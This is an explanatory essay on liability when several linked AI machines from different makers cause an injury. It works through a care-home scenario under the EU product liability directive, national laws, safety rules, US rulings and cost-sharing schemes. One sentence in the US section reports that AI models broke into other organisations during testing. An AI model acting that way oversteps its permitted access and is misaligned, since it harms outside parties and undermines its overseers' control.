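Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. Defendants can rebut each presumption.

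These rules work better for a dispute over one complicated product than for a dispute over three. The disclosure rule applies to defendants, and national law decides what anyone else must hand over. If the resident sues only the delivery robot's maker, she may not get the companion robot's log, so she has a reason to sue all three makers at the start. A maker also cannot disclose entries that its robot overwrote after 24 hours, and it is uncertain whether a court would count that loss against the maker.

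The "likely" test also has a gap. Suppose a message between two robots vanished, and the evidence gives a 50% chance that the sender never sent it and a 50% chance that the receiver lost it. If "likely" means more than 50%, the resident's claims against both makers fail, even though one of them certainly made a faulty robot. She might do better by arguing that both products were defective because neither raised an alarm when the message went missing.

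### Several makers liable for one injury

Companies that are liable for the same damage under the directive are liable *jointly and severally*, meaning the resident can collect the full €90,000 from any one of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. A maker whose product was not defective is not jointly liable, no matter how closely that product was linked to a defective one.

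A maker also remains fully liable to the resident when someone else contributed to the harm. The delivery robot's maker cannot pay her less because the nurse should have checked. It can ask for a reduction only if the resident, or someone she is responsible for, was at fault, and no contract can limit what she receives.

If a maker is based outside the EU, an injured person can claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. This matters for the many humanoids made in China. The injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

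Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the home cannot use it to recover its own losses. The directive also excludes privacy violations and purely financial losses, so a resident whose robots shared private information about her would need to claim under a different law.

### National laws in December 2026

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and many are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take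 effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*).

Delay can hurt claimants, because a directive generally gives one private party no rights against another until national law implements it. If Austria has no new law when a robot injures someone in January, that person may have to sue under the old rules or seek damages from the state. Courts must interpret the old rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

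The finished national laws will differ. Under the *development risk defence*, a maker escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A maker whose robot failed in a combination no one had seen before would naturally turn to this defence. Germany keeps it for almost all products, while Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith. Finland and Sweden have also proposed gentler wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

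According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), it is also unsettled whether a claimant in Germany can still bring an ordinary negligence claim against a maker. The directive preserves claims based on something other than a defect, and its recitals mention fault as an example, which favours letting negligence claims continue.

### Safety rules for connected machines

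Other EU laws set requirements that makers must meet before anyone is hurt.

| Law | When it applies | What it requires of connected machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Connecting another device, or losing a wireless control link, must not create a hazard; the machine must record changes to its safety software |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Makers must report exploited flaws, supply security updates and limit how far their products can disrupt other devices' services |
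| AI Act, rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 as adopted; the European Commission proposed in 2025 a delay to August 2028 at the latest | Automatic logs, human oversight, and protection against errors and attacks |

These rules also matter after an accident, because breaking one can trigger the presumption of a defect. The directive's recitals apply this to products that lack the logging the law requires, so a maker that saves money by keeping no records may make it easier for a claimant to win. The AI Act would also require organisations that use high-risk AI to keep its logs for at least six months, which would have solved the delivery robot's 24-hour problem. Whether a care robot counts as high-risk depends on what its AI does and which product rules cover it.

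Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that learns of an attack on a flaw in its product must warn the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team within 24 hours, report in more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report later (Mittelstand Cafe, *Aktiv ausgenutzte Schwachstellen*, 2026). *CRA-Gesetz* (Löw, 2026) reports that Germany has given its cybersecurity office the power to have unsafe products taken off the market. The reporting duty would probably not have sped up the 20-week repair of the Shark vacuums, since nobody is known to have attacked them outside a test.

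The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have helped people suing for negligence by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The product liability directive covers much of the same ground for claims against makers. The withdrawal matters more for claims against a business that uses AI, such as the care home, because these still depend on ordinary national rules of proof.

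### Rulings and gaps in the United States

The United States has no general federal product liability law like the EU directive, and the rules come mainly from the states. Legal commentators see large gaps. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published in the online journal Just Security, that gaps remain "especially for AI model developers". Weil (2026) argues in the same journal, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, that the law must change before AI companies will answer for their systems' conduct. After AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations during testing, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that no one could yet say who was liable.

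In the care home example, suppose the delivery robot's maker rents an LLM from a fourth company, and the LLM's output wrongly indicates that the resident has taken her pill. The LLM's developer never dealt with the resident, may not have known that a robot would use its model when delivering medicine, and can argue that the robot's maker should have checked the output.

Courts have ruled on narrower questions than the commentary covers. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault for a fatal crash in which the driver had been using its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and assigned the rest of the fault to the driver. Compensation was $129 million, but Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Under the EU directive, a liable manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation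 even though the driver was also at fault.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a case about a teenager's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app to go ahead, but only where it concerned the app's design. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether the app was defective.

An older case suggests how courts could treat the message lost between two robots. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could prove that his shot had not caused the injury. The rule would help the resident only if both robot makers had been careless, because the court relied on both hunters having done wrong.

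Since January 2026, a California statute has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their system did not cause the harm or that others were at fault. None of these rulings involved machines from different makers that exchanged messages, so how US courts would handle such a case is largely a guess.

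### Whom the resident could sue

Suppose all three of the care home's products went on sale after the new EU rules took effect, and the investigator's account of the missed dose is correct.

| Possible defendant | Main argument against it | Hardest point to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot's maker | The robot treated an empty cup as proof that she had taken her pill | That the missed dose caused the stroke |
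| Scheduling agent's maker | The agent did not notice that its message had gone unanswered | That the public can expect such a check, and that the fault was not in the network |
| Companion robot's maker | The robot repeated an unconfirmed report as fact | That accurately repeating another machine's report can be a defect |
| Care home | It connected the machines without testing for late or false messages | What a careful home would have done |
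| Nurse | She relied on the report | That trusting a machine with a good record was unreasonable |

The delivery robot's maker is the best party for the claimant to sue. A robot that reports an undelivered dose as given arguably has an obvious malfunction, which would create a presumption of defect. If a court disagreed, the claimant could still use the sensor reading in the log as evidence of a defect. The maker could blame the lost schedule update, but lost messages are foreseeable and the robot should stay safe when they occur.

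The claim against the companion robot's maker is much less certain. If the maker sold the robot for conversation, people may not expect it to verify medical reports. But if the maker advertised it as a way to keep nurses informed about medicines, people can reasonably expect the robot at least to name its source.

The home's insurer may well pay first, because the resident has a contract with the home and knows where to find the home, while suing three technology companies requires expensive experts. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the makers. The ban on limiting liability by contract protects the resident but not the home, so the supply contracts may determine who finally bears the cost.

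In the United States, the resident would have some advantages. She could usually demand relevant records from companies she had not sued. Many states require a claimant who alleges a faulty design to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and checking the cup before setting off would have been a cheap one. But she could have more trouble collecting. Suppose a jury put 40% of the fault on the delivery robot's maker, 20% on the scheduling agent's, 10% on the companion robot's and 30% on the home. If her losses were $90,000 and the delivery robot's maker had gone bankrupt, she would receive only $54,000 in a state where each party pays just its own share.

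### Four ways to assign the cost

**Strict liability** makes a party pay without proof of carelessness. The best argument for it is that makers and operators choose the risk, know most about it and can spread the cost across all their customers. But under the EU directive the claimant still has to prove a defect, which is especially hard when machines are linked. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable for harm it causes, whether or not it is defective. That would simplify the resident's case, but a small care home might have to pay for a fault it could not detect or repair, or give up useful robots to avoid the risk.

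*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes another way to decide who should carry strict liability, proposed by three Harvard researchers, Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain. They sort AI systems by danger and by whether anyone is accountable for them, much as medieval English law sorted animals. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, and a system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but has an owner who can pay. Openly shared models with no single owner are like foxes, and dangerous agents beyond anyone's control are like wolves. The scheme is clear for a single system but harder to apply to linked ones, such as the machines in the care home, which together caused a stroke although each might be classed as a Pomeranian.

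The physicist Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that whoever accepts a message is responsible for relying on it, and that an agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. This gives operators a good reason to check what their machines accept. As a rule for compensation, however, it would put too much of the liability on the last person in the chain, here the nurse.

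Under **joint liability**, the victim does not have to work out each company's share, which the companies are better placed to do. However, a minor contributor may have to pay for everyone. If the companion robot's maker were liable and its fair share were 5%, it might have to pay the full €90,000 and then try to recover €85,500 from the others. Large companies might therefore refuse to connect to small ones that could not pay their share. Despite these drawbacks, it seems fairer to place the risk that one company is bankrupt on the other liable companies than on the resident.

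**Compulsory insurance** keeps money available for victims even if a maker closes, as the maker of the Moxie robot did. For example, under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was at fault. This way, the victim doesn't have to wait while experts argue about software. The EU directive does not require insurance, though countries may set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody solvent to sue.

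Linked machines are harder to insure because they can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 homes, each with a 1% chance per year of a €100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about €1 million a year, and almost never more than €2 million. If one faulty update would cause all the claims at once, the average is still €1 million, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes €100 million. Insurers would therefore need to know which models and servers the homes share, and might need government backing for the largest losses.

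**Legal personhood** would let a victim sue the machine itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". The idea is most appealing for agents that hold money and have no identifiable owner, because a victim could then claim against the agent's own funds.

Legal personhood for robots with owners would mainly help the owners. A company could give its robot €1,000, call it a separate person and leave the resident to claim damages from that money alone. Air Canada tried much the same argument about its chatbot. Burgess imagines the law treating an agent first as an object, then as a minor and only later as a responsible individual, but someone else would still have to pay while the agent was treated as a minor. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers criminal responsibility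 for AI agents and finds it unsatisfying in practice. It is also unclear whether the "person" would be each body, the fleet or the model when 20 robots share one model.

The most promising arrangement combines strict and joint liability for makers with compulsory insurance for operators of machines that can seriously injure people. The home's insurer would pay the resident quickly, and it has the skills and the incentive to find out whose machine failed. Giving agents legal personhood would add little unless ownerless agents become common, and even then someone would have to make sure they had money to pay.
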